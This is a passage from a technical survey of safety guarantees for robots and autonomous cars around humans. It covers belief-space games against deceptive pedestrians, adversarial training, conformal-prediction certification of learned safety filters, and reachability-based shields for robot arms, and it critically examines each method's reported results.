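|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the assumption held, the new policy was as safe as the robust one and a quarter faster, and it took only 0.24 s longer than the policy that relied on its best guess. Proposition 1 predicts this safety result, so the trials mainly confirm that the grid was fine enough. The time saved is more informative, because no theorem predicts how much time a car saves by taking its future learning into account.

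When people broke the assumption, the new policy failed 33 times and the contingency policy 37 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robust policy still never failed, because its admissible set does not depend on the belief. Lowering the threshold $b_{\min}$ protects against less likely human types but probably lengthens crossing times. A Deception Game policy computed with $b_{\min}=5\%$ would have covered these humans too, but the study tested only one value.

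### Training the car against an opponent

With a car that steers realistically and a human who moves in two directions, the crossing has eight dimensions, too many for a grid. For problems of this size, Hu and colleagues use the training method from *ISAACS* (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety; Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022). The method is a form of adversarial reinforcement learning, which SLIDE also uses. It trains one neural network for the car, one for its opponent and a third, the critic, to estimate the value function.

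Training runs many simulated games between the car's network and the opponent's network and stores every step. For each stored step, it moves the critic's estimate for the current state closer to the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, which is calculated from the critic's estimate for the next state. It then shifts the car's network towards actions with a higher estimated value and the opponent's network towards actions with a lower one. Hsu and colleagues also play different versions of the two networks against each other and rank them on a leaderboard.

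The equation needs a small change before a network can learn from it. Without a target, the undiscounted version is $V=\min\{g,\max\min V^{+}\}$, where $V^{+}$ is the value at the next state. If the smallest possible margin is −5, then $V=-10$ everywhere satisfies this equation, although it says nothing about safety. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

$$V=(1-\gamma)\,g+\gamma\min\{g,\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}V^{+}\}.$$

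A constant value is no longer a solution, because the first term makes the solution depend on the actual margin in each state. Repeated updates now converge to a single solution if the value of every state is stored exactly. However, dangers far in the future count slightly less.

Two additions adapt the method to the belief-space game. At every simulated step, the program runs the same learning algorithm that the car will use on the road and passes the updated belief to the networks, so nobody has to write an equation for how the belief changes. The simulator also corrects any opponent action outside the admissible set, which enforces the inference hypothesis throughout training.

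Training of this kind can fail to settle, because the car may learn to dodge left, the opponent then learns to block the left, the car switches to the right, and so on. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) address this by letting the opponent learn faster than the controller and by making the critic account for how both will respond to its changes. They prove local convergence, meaning that training settles if it starts close enough to a suitable pair of strategies. The proof does not rule out a quite different attack that would defeat the controller. In tests on a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, the resulting controller withstood tugging forces better than one trained with an earlier method.

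Proposition 1 therefore gives no guarantee for a learned policy, even if people always obey the inference hypothesis. Hsu and colleagues tested their learned policy on a simulated race car with five state variables, for which they could also compute the exact solution. The policy was mostly safe but sometimes failed. It did not fail when they added a filter that allowed an action only after checking that the car could still recover from it under every admissible disturbance. Hu and colleagues' car follows its learned policy directly, without such a check.

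### A neural predictor with 64 forecasts

Modern self-driving cars often predict traffic with large neural networks, for which no simple belief update exists. Hu and colleagues tested their method with one such network, Motion Transformer, at an intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The network uses 1.1 s of recent motion to forecast 64 possible trajectories for the other car over the next 8 s, each with a probability.

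Each trajectory is one hypothesis. The car computes the acceleration and steering angle that the trajectory requires, and allows for deviations by the other driver of up to 2 m/s² and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). This range covers 8% of the combinations of acceleration and steering that the other car is capable of. The car ignores forecasts with a probability below 5%. The belief has 192 dimensions, made up of two predicted controls and a probability for each forecast. The two cars add eight more, for a total of 200.

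The car first practised staying on the road and reaching its target without an opponent, because training was otherwise unstable. The value function has two parts, one for the road and one for the other car. The second part can make the estimated outcome worse but never better, since a car that has left the road has failed wherever the other car is.

Hu and colleagues compared the trained car with a robust car, which guarded against all possible actions, and a car with a conventional planner, which recomputed its path whenever the forecasts changed. In the main example, the oncoming driver suddenly turned left. The trained car had slowed down when a left turn became likely, and it passed safely even though the driver then tried to block it. The robust car also got through, but with more violent manoeuvres, and the car with the conventional planner collided. In two other encounters, the trained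 car stayed safe, while the robust car left the road and the car with the conventional planner collided again. When the other car replayed a recorded drive, all three got through.

These results come from individual runs at one intersection and include no failure rates. They show that the method can work with a black-box predictor, but not how safe the resulting car is. The runs also revealed a weakness in the predictor. The trained opponent found small deviations from the expected motion that dramatically changed the forecasts within a short time, and it used them to intercept the robot. A planner that relies on the latest forecast and keeps replanning is vulnerable to these sudden changes.

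### Do people deceive cars?

Hardly anyone crossing a road tries to hide how fast they can go, and most pedestrians want drivers to know what they are about to do. Designing a car to plan for deception may therefore seem absurd.

However, the deceiver is a milder assumption than the human in the robust analysis, who can take any action of any type at any moment. The deceiver is limited to actions that fit what the car has seen so far. The worst outcome over a smaller set of actions can't be worse, so every state that is safe in the robust analysis is also safe in the belief-space game. In the five-dimensional study, allowing for deception added 0.24 s compared with trusting the best guess, and guarding against everything added 1.78 s.

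A person's motion can also mislead the car without any intent to deceive. A jogger who crosses at 2 m/s gives the car in the example no more evidence than a rider who is deliberately holding back, and the car has to be safe around both. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu argues that a highly exploitative opponent is also useful for testing, because less aggressive people will typically cause no more failures. In the 18-dimensional version of the crossing, the failure rate was 5.7% against a trained deceiver and 0.5% with noisily rational people, which fits this argument.

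The assumption is harder to defend with the neural predictor. A human driver does not know which tiny steering movements will make it predict wrongly, so a car that guards against them may slow down for attacks that never happen. Similar movements might still occur by accident, but nobody has measured how often they do in ordinary traffic.

The greater danger is that the game assumes too much about people who have no strategy at all. The guarantee does not cover the rider who waits at the kerb, even though the rider is not trying to deceive anyone. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* gives delayed inference and badly chosen limits or thresholds as reasons why people's actions are likely to leave the admissible set in practice. The game by definition restricts a deceiver to that set, so guarding against deception does not protect against these errors.

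### Robots that act to find out

In the belief-space game, the car can act to speed up its own learning, whereas the time-to-learn analysis treated the robot as an observer that waits for evidence. In one run of the 18-dimensional crossing, a human hid their type by alternating between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements. The car then steered left. To stay in its way, the human had to move in a direction a Segway cannot go, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front of them, because a pedestrian was too slow to get back in time.

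Control theorists call this dual control, because each action both moves the system and produces information. The car probes only when doing so improves its chance of getting past safely, because the equation contains no separate reward for certainty.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, make the search for information an explicit aim. Their robot steers people towards critical decision points, states in which different goals call for different next actions. It measures how informative a state $s$ is by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

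$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for a person with goal $i$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In a corridor that leads towards both of two goals, everyone walks ahead and $M$ is zero. Suppose that at the fork, 90% of people bound for the left-hand goal turn left and 90% of the others turn right. If $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences, $M$ is 0.8. The robot looks several moves ahead and weighs such states against progress on its own task. (The general algorithm as printed minimises a sum that includes $M$, which would make the robot avoid decision points. The disagreement presumably needs a minus sign.)

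In a simulated kitchen, a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The robot began with steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and left the person the steps that distinguish one recipe from another, such as fetching salt for oatmeal or sugar for a parfait. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake.

| Robot's method | Average number of extra steps |
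|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation (infers the goal, does not seek decision points) | 11.0 |

The information-gain robot chose the actions it expected to change its belief the most, and often committed itself to the wrong meal by fetching ingredients that the recipe did not need. Seeking information is therefore not enough if it gets in the way of the task. The simulated people followed the same recipe models that Ghose and colleagues had used to train the robot's goal predictor, which probably made their goals easier to infer than those of real cooks.

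The second task was a game of hide-and-seek, in which a robot had to catch a hider following one of several secret routes. The robot showed itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, then moved out of sight so that the hider would return to its original route and reveal which one it was. The robot caught the hider sooner than two simpler strategies did in all four simulated environments. In tests with real robots, it took 27 steps on average, 39 fewer than random exploration and 24 fewer than direct pursuit.

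One of the researchers played the human in the real trials of both tasks. The method assumes that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal and take turns with the robot. The hider made a fixed evasive move and then returned to their route, so they were not a deceiver in Hu and colleagues' sense. A hider who understood the robot's strategy could take a false turn at the decision point.

Ghose and colleagues weight information ten times as heavily as the task, a ratio they set by hand, and include no safety constraint. That is acceptable when the robot is fetching a spoon, but a car that drives towards a pedestrian to see which way they move may hit them. In the belief-space game, the car can take such an action only if it will still have a safe response to every admissible action the human might take next.

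## Certifying a learned safety filter whose inference is sometimes wrong

The proof for the belief-space game requires an exact value function and a person who never breaks the inference hypothesis. In the realistic version of the crossing, the joint state has 18 dimensions: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the belief about their type (pedestrian or Segway rider) and nine for the belief about their goal. A neural network therefore has to approximate the value function, and both the network and the inference can be wrong. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu drops both requirements and uses simulated runs to bound how often the whole system fails.

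The car's planner proposes an action, and the safety filter checks the joint state $z^+$ that would follow:

$$u_R=\begin{cases}u_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } V(z^+)\ge m,\\ u_{\text{emergency}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As before, a positive value means safe. A larger margin $m$ makes the filter intervene earlier and shrinks the learned safe set, which contains all joint states with $V(z)\ge m$. (The check also depends on the person's next action, which a real car would have to predict.)

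Hu compared this filter with one that ignores the belief and guards against every action. Both came from the same kind of adversarial training, and each faced an opponent trained to cause failures (collisions or leaving the road).

| Filter | Safe trials | Trials finished within 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the belief, $m=0$ | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Ignores the belief | 77.7% | 37.6% |

The completion rate is higher than the safe rate, so it must include some failed trials. The more cautious filter was also less safe, which is surprising because the robust car never failed in the exact five-dimensional study. The cautious filter's failures here probably come from errors in the network, or from starts where no response is safe against every possible action. Even the better filter failed in 5.7% of trials, and a thousand trials alone do not show how far its true failure rate might be from that figure.

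### From a list of errors to a bound

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a program forecasts where pedestrians will walk, and engineers note its largest error on each of 99 recorded walks. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 m. If the next walk is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.8 m. For $N$ recorded errors and a permitted miss rate $a$, the bound is the error with rank

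$$\lceil (N+1)(1-a)\rceil .$$

This argument requires no model of the pedestrian and no assumption about the quality of the forecasts; poor forecasts only make the bound larger. It does require the 100 walks to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent walks from the same population meet this condition.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 walks that the engineers might have recorded. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, distinguish this average from the coverage of the bound computed from a single set, which follows a beta distribution. In this example, about one set in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 85% of new walks. Since engineers usually have only one set, they also need to know the probability that its bound covers too few new walks.

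Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, used this idea to certify learned safe sets for a single system. The engineers simulate $N$ runs from random starts in the safe set and score each run by its smallest safety margin, which is negative if the run contains a failure. Let $k$ be the number of failed runs. If a failure rate $p$ and a small probability $\eta$ satisfy

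$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{N-i}\ \le\ \eta ,$$

then the true failure rate is at most $p$, with confidence of at least $1-\eta$.

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $p$. If two of 100 runs fail, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 6.2%, because at that rate two or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures, the condition becomes $(1-p)^N\le\eta$.

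For a plain count of failures, this is the limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The formula does not depend on the network, the belief or the number of dimensions, so engineers can apply it to a system far too large to analyze on a grid. However, they cannot use it to find out why a run failed.

### Counting every failure

Hu first applied the condition directly to the belief-space filter, with $m=0.1$, runs of 10 s and $\eta=0.001\%$. Each run started from random positions and a random belief. The car failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19%. The binomial condition then gives a failure rate of at most 2.66%, which is a certified safe rate of 97.34%. With so many runs, requiring very high confidence raises the bound only slightly, from 2.37% at 95% confidence.

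A small $\eta$ also protects against errors from repeated testing. If the bound comes out too high, the engineers may repeat the test with a larger margin or more runs, and each repetition is another chance that a lucky sample makes the filter look safer than it is. With $\eta=0.001\%$, the chance that any of the certificates is wrong is at most 0.1% even after a hundred repetitions.

The failures were very unevenly distributed. Inference failed in 475 runs, meaning that the person took at least one action outside the admissible set.

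| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference failed | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| Inference held throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |

These figures suggest that the learned filter works well as long as the admissible set contains what the person does. They do not prove that wrong inference caused the 338 failures, because a starting state that makes inference hard, such as one with the person already close to the car's path, may also make safe driving hard.

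A larger margin raises the certified safe rate, which reached 98.7% at $m=0.7$. But it excludes starting states throughout the state space, including many where both the inference and the filter would have worked.

### The trusted inference region

Hu therefore excludes only the starts where the inference is likely to fail. A score $h(z)$, which is negative when the inference looks unreliable, defines the trusted inference region:

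$$\Omega=\{z:\ V(z)\ge m\ \text{ and }\ h(z)\ge 0\}.$$

In the crossing study, $h$ is a classifier that predicts from the initial joint state whether all of the person's actions over the next 10 s will stay inside the admissible set. Hu trained it on a million random starts, each labelled by simulating what followed. On 200,000 further starts, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. A classifier that accepted every start would have misclassified roughly 4% to 6%. With a modern trajectory predictor, designers could instead build the score from the predictor's confidence.

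The certification test, the Joint Inference-Safety Test, is the same as before except that all 20,000 starts come from the trusted region. A run still counts as a failure whenever the car collides or leaves the road, even if the classifier wrongly predicted that the inference would hold. Classifier errors therefore make the bound worse but cannot invalidate it.

| | All starts in the safe set | Trusted region only |
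|---|---|---|
| Failures where inference failed | 338 | 101 |
| Failures where inference held | 100 | 6 |
| Observed failure rate | 2.19% | 0.54% |
| Certified failure rate | 2.66% | 0.79% |
| Certified safe rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

At low and moderate margins, the trusted region consistently raised the certified safe rate by one to two percentage points. Its rejection rate was about as low as the classifier's 4.67%. To certify the same safe rate directly, the filter needs a larger margin, which makes it reject far more starts. Hu shows those rejection rates only in a plot, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

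The classifier also removed almost all the failures in which the inference had worked, which fell from 100 to six in the table. This does not fit the explanation that it works by removing inference failures. It probably learned to recognise difficult starts in general. A natural comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same million simulations to predict collisions directly, but Hu did not test one and recommends choosing the inference score independently of the safety filter. The direct method in this comparison did not have the additional training data, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from judging the inference and how much from having any good predictor of failure.

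Hu says the method helps most when wrong inference causes most failures. If the filter's network were the main source of error, rejecting starting states where the inference is doubtful would exclude many safe runs and few unsafe ones.

### What a 99.21% safe rate covers

The certified rate is an average over random starts in the trusted region, so the car could fail every time from a small group of starts as long as they make up less than 0.79% of the sample. If real encounters begin in such states more often than the random ones did, the real failure rate will be higher. For example, pedestrians step out from between parked cars more often than a uniform sample of positions would suggest.

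All 20,000 runs also used one fixed opponent, which was trained to exploit the car but may not produce every kind of behaviour that causes trouble. If it never waits at the kerb before riding off, for example, the runs contain no evidence about Segway riders who do. Hu states that the guarantee holds for the simulated distribution, not for the worst possible opponent.

The car checks only at the start of an interaction whether it is in the trusted region. If it is, the filter runs for the full 10 s, even if the belief later enters a region the classifier would reject. This matches the certification runs, which also continued regardless of what happened after the start.

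For longer interactions, Hu suggests repeating the check. The statistics are then less clear, because the states a car reaches mid-encounter are not random draws from the trusted region. Even if the 0.79% bound held for every 10 s window, the bound for a minute would be about 4.7%. The car may also be outside the trusted region when it is halfway across the junction.

If the car starts outside the region, it can refuse to use the filter, which in assisted driving means handing control back to the human driver, or it can switch to a more conservative filter certified for that state. A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, and a human driver may need more time to take over than the encounter allows.

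The certificate does not cover what happens after the classifier rejects a start, although the rejected starts are the dangerous ones. If the classifier also rejects 4.67% of starts inside the safe set, then about 36% of those rejected starts would have to fail under the original filter to explain the drop in the observed failure rate from 2.19% to 0.54%. If the fallback failed in 22.3% of the rejected starts, the same rate as the filter that ignores the belief, the failure rate over all starts would be about 1.6%, three times the rate inside the trusted region. Hu reports no results for a fallback.

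### A car that changes its own data

The bound depends on exchangeability, so new encounters must come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Hu assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change this distribution. This holds in the simulation because the filter was active in every run, so the data include the opponent's reactions to it. The assumption fails if engineers change the planner or the margin, or if real people react differently from the simulated opponent.

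A change in the robot's own behaviour is enough to cause such a shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings do not show what would happen if the car accelerated. If engineers use them to justify faster driving, they create a situation for which they have no data.

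One reply is to adjust the bound while the robot is moving. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) compare each forecast with what the other agent then does. Let $a$ be the target miss rate and $a_t$ the rate that the robot currently uses to choose its bound from the ranked errors. After each step, the robot sets

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\lambda\,(a-e_t),$$

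where $e_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda$ is a step size. With a target of 10% and $\lambda=0.05$, every miss lowers $a_t$ by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the region that the robot avoids, and every hit raises it by 0.5 points. After three misses in a row, $a_t$ is below zero and the robot uses the largest error that is physically possible.

This method requires no exchangeability, but its guarantee is weaker. Over $T$ steps, the average probability that the bound holds is at least

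$$1-a-\frac{a_0+\lambda}{\lambda\,T}.$$

If the robot updates 20 times per second and starts at $a_0=10\%$, the guaranteed average is 75% for the first second and 89.7% for the first 50 seconds. The misses may still come when they matter most, such as when a pedestrian turns towards the robot. The theorem also covers only forecasts one step (0.05 s) ahead and assumes that the planner always finds a plan.

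Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee. With a target miss rate of 2.5%, the planner had a feasible plan in 83.8% of the simulations, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. With a conventional Kalman filter, the planner had a feasible plan in 97.1% of simulations and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those, though it stayed almost twice as far away on average. The researchers attribute the missing plans to sudden changes in the size of the avoided region when the step size is too large. A frisbee doesn't react to a drone, so these simulations test changing prediction errors but not interaction. More recently, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combined adaptive updating with learned Hamilton-Jacobi safety filters.

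### Recalibrating after every change

If the robot's new policy changes how people behave, engineers can collect new data under that policy and calibrate again. Binny and Dixit repeat this until the data stop changing. They prove that the process converges if each change in the data, through the new bound and plan, causes a smaller change in the next data. In simulations with two and three agents, their method's success rates were up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

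However, the robot may be unsafe before the process settles. Suppose a car keeps a safety radius $r$ from a pedestrian's predicted path, in addition to a fixed minimum gap. People step further aside when the car passes closer, and the radius needed to cover 90% of them is $1.2-0.5r$ metres. With a cautious radius of 2 m, people hardly react, so 0.2 m appears to be enough. But if the car then uses 0.2 m, people step aside much further, and covering 90% of them requires 1.1 m. Starting from 2 m, repeated calibration gives 0.2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.88 m, and eventually settles at 0.8 m. Any radius below 0.8 m is too small for the behaviour it causes.

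Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for people's reaction before the car changes its policy. Let $r_j$ be the current radius, $q_j$ the radius that the latest data support, and $\kappa$ a bound on how strongly a change of radius can affect people's deviations. The next radius must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

If the data allow a smaller radius, the smallest solution is

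$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In the example, $\kappa=0.5$, and the car's radius shrinks from 2 m to $(0.2+0.5\times 2)/1.5=0.8$ m, which is exactly what people then need. If people reacted less strongly than $\kappa$ allows, the radius would approach its final value in several safe steps. This gives a guarantee for every policy along the way, at a chosen confidence, whereas Binny and Dixit aim for a guarantee at the end.

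Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that leaves out this reaction. They ran the simulation 1,000 times under each policy, with a target of 90% coverage. Their method kept the pedestrian inside the predicted region at least that often while the region's radius shrank. With recalibration alone, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later, while with a single calibration at the start, it collapsed.

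In a second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds. No method had a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep out of the way. The simulation used $\kappa=0.6$, although the proof of convergence requires $\kappa<1/3$. The safety guarantee for each round does not require that condition.

The method depends on a reliable $\kappa$, which may not exist for real pedestrians. A person at the kerb decides either to cross or to wait, and a slightly slower car can change that decision, putting the person several metres from where they would otherwise have been. The car must also start with a radius known to be safe, and it needs many encounters under each policy before it may change to the next.

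Hu names both methods as possible extensions of the certificate. The belief-space filter would be hard to fit into either, because it switches abruptly between the planner and the emergency manoeuvre. A slight change in $m$ can therefore completely change the car's action in some states, whereas both convergence proofs assume that small changes in the bound have small effects. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' basic planner also fixes the car's whole sequence of actions before each run, so it has no belief to update while the person is crossing.

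## Guarantees that do not need a list of goals

Most failures of the certified safety filter happened in runs where the person acted outside the admissible set. Any method that relies on a list of hypotheses carries this risk. Two other designs avoid it by using bounds on people's movements instead of a list. One protects a worker beside a robot arm and assumes only a limit on how fast each body part can move. The other, built for cars, measures how hard another vehicle accelerates, brakes and turns, and plans for actions within the observed range.

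### A robot arm that always has a stop ready

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms. (The name stands for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis.) A planner chooses the arm's movements, and the shield checks them. In the hardware tests it repeated this cycle about 167 times per second:

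1. Take the next time step of the planned motion.
2. Append a stop, in which the arm brakes along the same path until it is at rest.
3. Compute everywhere that each of the person's body parts could be before the arm has stopped, and everywhere that the arm itself will be.
4. If these regions never overlap at the same time, execute the one planned step. Otherwise continue on the last motion that passed the check, which means braking.

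The regions for the body parts are worst-case forward reachable sets. They allow each part to move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, a limit from an industrial standard, and add a margin for measurement errors and delays. The regions stay small because the check only has to look ahead until the arm stops. For an arm that stops in 0.3 s, they extend 0.48 m around each body part.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later moment it has a checked motion that ends in a stop. If the next check passes, the arm takes one more step and again has a checked stop available. If the check fails, the arm follows the old stop to its end, and the earlier check already covered every place the person could reach by then. The same argument applies to every later cycle.

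Each check allows for everything the person could do within the speed limit, so later observations cannot invalidate it, as they could in the corridor example of the first section. The shield never infers what the person wants, so it has no belief that could turn out to be wrong.

### How hard the arm may hit

By default, an earlier version of the shield stopped the arm before any contact. According to *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), this was too restrictive for tasks such as handing over an object, so a second mode instead slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues also warn that robots that only avoid contact may stop so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible.

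The version by Thumm and colleagues permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person against something. The shield rules out clamping if the body part cannot reach a table, a wall or another part of the arm, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. The energy calculation counts only the joints between the base and the part that makes contact, because turning the wrist does not make the elbow hit harder.

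These limits are for a hand. The speeds in brackets apply to an arm that strikes with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the value Thumm and colleagues calculated for one of their tests.

| Shape of the tool | Hand could be clamped | Hand is free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
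| Thin sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.65 m/s) |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt tool. The two limits come from different sources, and those for blunt tools do not account for a hand that can move away.

The energy rule also assumes that people do not move into a hurtful contact, so it counts only the robot arm's speed. By the paper's figures, a hand weighs about 0.6 kg and carries 0.77 J at 1.6 m/s, well above the hand's limit of 0.49 J. The shield predicts where a fast-moving hand could be but does not protect the hand from an impact caused by its own speed.

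To measure efficiency, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still. They then simulated the arm's response to these recordings. The table shows how much of its planned motion the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an arm that had no safety method.

| Safety method | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
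| Always move at 0.25 m/s or less | 38.5% |
| Stop as late as possible before contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The energy rule produces a large gain. A test in which a person worked beside the moving arm confirmed this, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping before contact. The last two rows are harder to explain, because distinguishing between types of contact should matter little with a blunt tool, which has the same limits for both types.

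In 100 clamping tests with a force sensor, the arm never exceeded a limit. It also struck a pendulum at energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J, and the height of the pendulum's swing never indicated more energy than the limit allowed. The swing measures only the energy the arm passed on, so the arm may have had more.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks a deployed robot's trajectories against these limits and finds a peak of 0.295 J, which is 60% of the limit for a hand but far above the 0.11 J that Thumm and colleagues allow for a face. The analysis excludes the head because the robot works below 1.2 m, so it does not cover a worker who bends down.

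### Predicting the body from camera images

The speed limit is the same in every direction, although a hand reaching for a screw is unlikely to suddenly move backwards. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with a learned prediction. The system also needs only cameras, whereas the earlier experiments used motion tracking.

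A neural network locates 13 joints of the body in the camera images. A second network takes the last two seconds of movement and predicts each joint's position at ten moments over the next 0.4 s, together with a standard deviation $\sigma$. Conformal prediction, the statistical method from the previous section, turns this into a sphere around each predicted position with radius

$$r = q\,\sigma .$$

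To find $q$, Thumm, Frei and colleagues divide each error in a set of calibration recordings by the $\sigma$ the network gave for it, then take the 99.99th percentile of the results. If $q$ is 6 and the network gives a standard deviation of 2 cm, the sphere has a radius of 12 cm. The shield joins neighbouring spheres into body parts and runs the same check as before. Between the ten moments and after the last one, the spheres grow at 2 m/s, the speed limit this paper uses.

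The data come from Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. Recordings of five people were used for training, half of the recordings of a sixth for calibration, and those of a seventh for testing. The table compares the result with a version that starts from the last observed pose and lets the spheres grow at 2 m/s.

| | Speed limit | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions outside their sphere | 0.0005% | 0.016% |
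| Median volume | 0.686 m³ | 0.090 m³ |
| Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | 3.24 m³ | 0.65 m³ |

The median volume is 7.6 times smaller, which should let the arm keep moving when people are closer. Thumm, Frei and colleagues do not measure how much more work the arm gets done. They apply only the rule against any contact, not the energy limits. The miss rate of 0.016% is above the target of 0.01%. A 99.99% rank requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, and all of the examples used show the same person, whose movements may not be exchangeable with other people's.

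The induction also becomes weaker. A checked stop is safe only if the person stays inside the predicted spheres until the arm has stopped, and the next camera image may show that they have not. The question is then how often a miss leads to a collision. Let $F$ be a prediction with at least one joint outside its sphere, and $D$ an unsafe contact that the check failed to prevent. With one check every 4 ms, or 900,000 per hour, the expected number of unsafe contacts per hour is

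$$900{,}000\times P(F)\times P(D\mid F).$$

The test recordings give an upper limit of 1.3% for $P(F)$. For $P(D\mid F)$, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm 265 billion times and found four unsafe contacts, which gives an upper limit of about $8\times10^{-11}$. The product is $9.5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below $10^{-6}$, the limit for performance level d, which collaborative robots commonly have to meet under an industrial safety standard.

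That figure is based on a person being in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, it would exceed the limit at 2.5 minutes and reach about 25 times the limit for a worker who stood there the whole hour. The 265 billion placements also reuse a few hundred failed predictions (436 before filtering), all from one person's recordings, so more placements would not show how other people move.

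The argument also still depends on the speed limit, because the researchers excluded test movements faster than 2 m/s. They state that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for certification, which also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults. Their system has a single processing channel with no backup.

A monitor checks whether camera images and movements resemble the training data. If an image does not, the system replaces the observed pose with one it predicted earlier. This reduced the share of unusable pose histories on the test data from 16.6% to 12.6%, but the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, though the paper does not give the number of trials.

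### Learning what another driver does

A car cannot rely on a quick stop as a robot arm can, so it has to plan further ahead. In *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the car learn a smaller action set for each nearby vehicle. Tyre grip might allow another driver to accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², but a cautious driver may never exceed 2 m/s². The planner is given the full range and tries to learn the part that each driver uses.

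After each time step, it calculates the other vehicle's acceleration from the change in velocity. It then finds the smallest set of a given shape that contains every acceleration observed so far. If the full set is $\{u: Hu\le \mathbf 1\}$, with one row of $H$ for each edge, the learned set is

$$\hat{\mathcal U}=\{u: H(u-y)\le s\}.$$

The vector $y$ shifts the centre of the set, and $s$ gives the distance of each edge from that centre as a fraction of its distance in the full set. To find both, the planner solves

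$$\min_{y,\,s,\,\rho}\ \sum_i s_i+\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad H(u-y)\le s\ \text{ for every observed } u,\quad Hy\le(1-\rho)\mathbf 1,\quad 0\le s\le\rho\mathbf 1 .$$

The auxiliary number $\rho$ keeps the learned set inside the full one. Finding the learned set is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. A faster version uses only the previous set and the latest observation, and takes about a millisecond.

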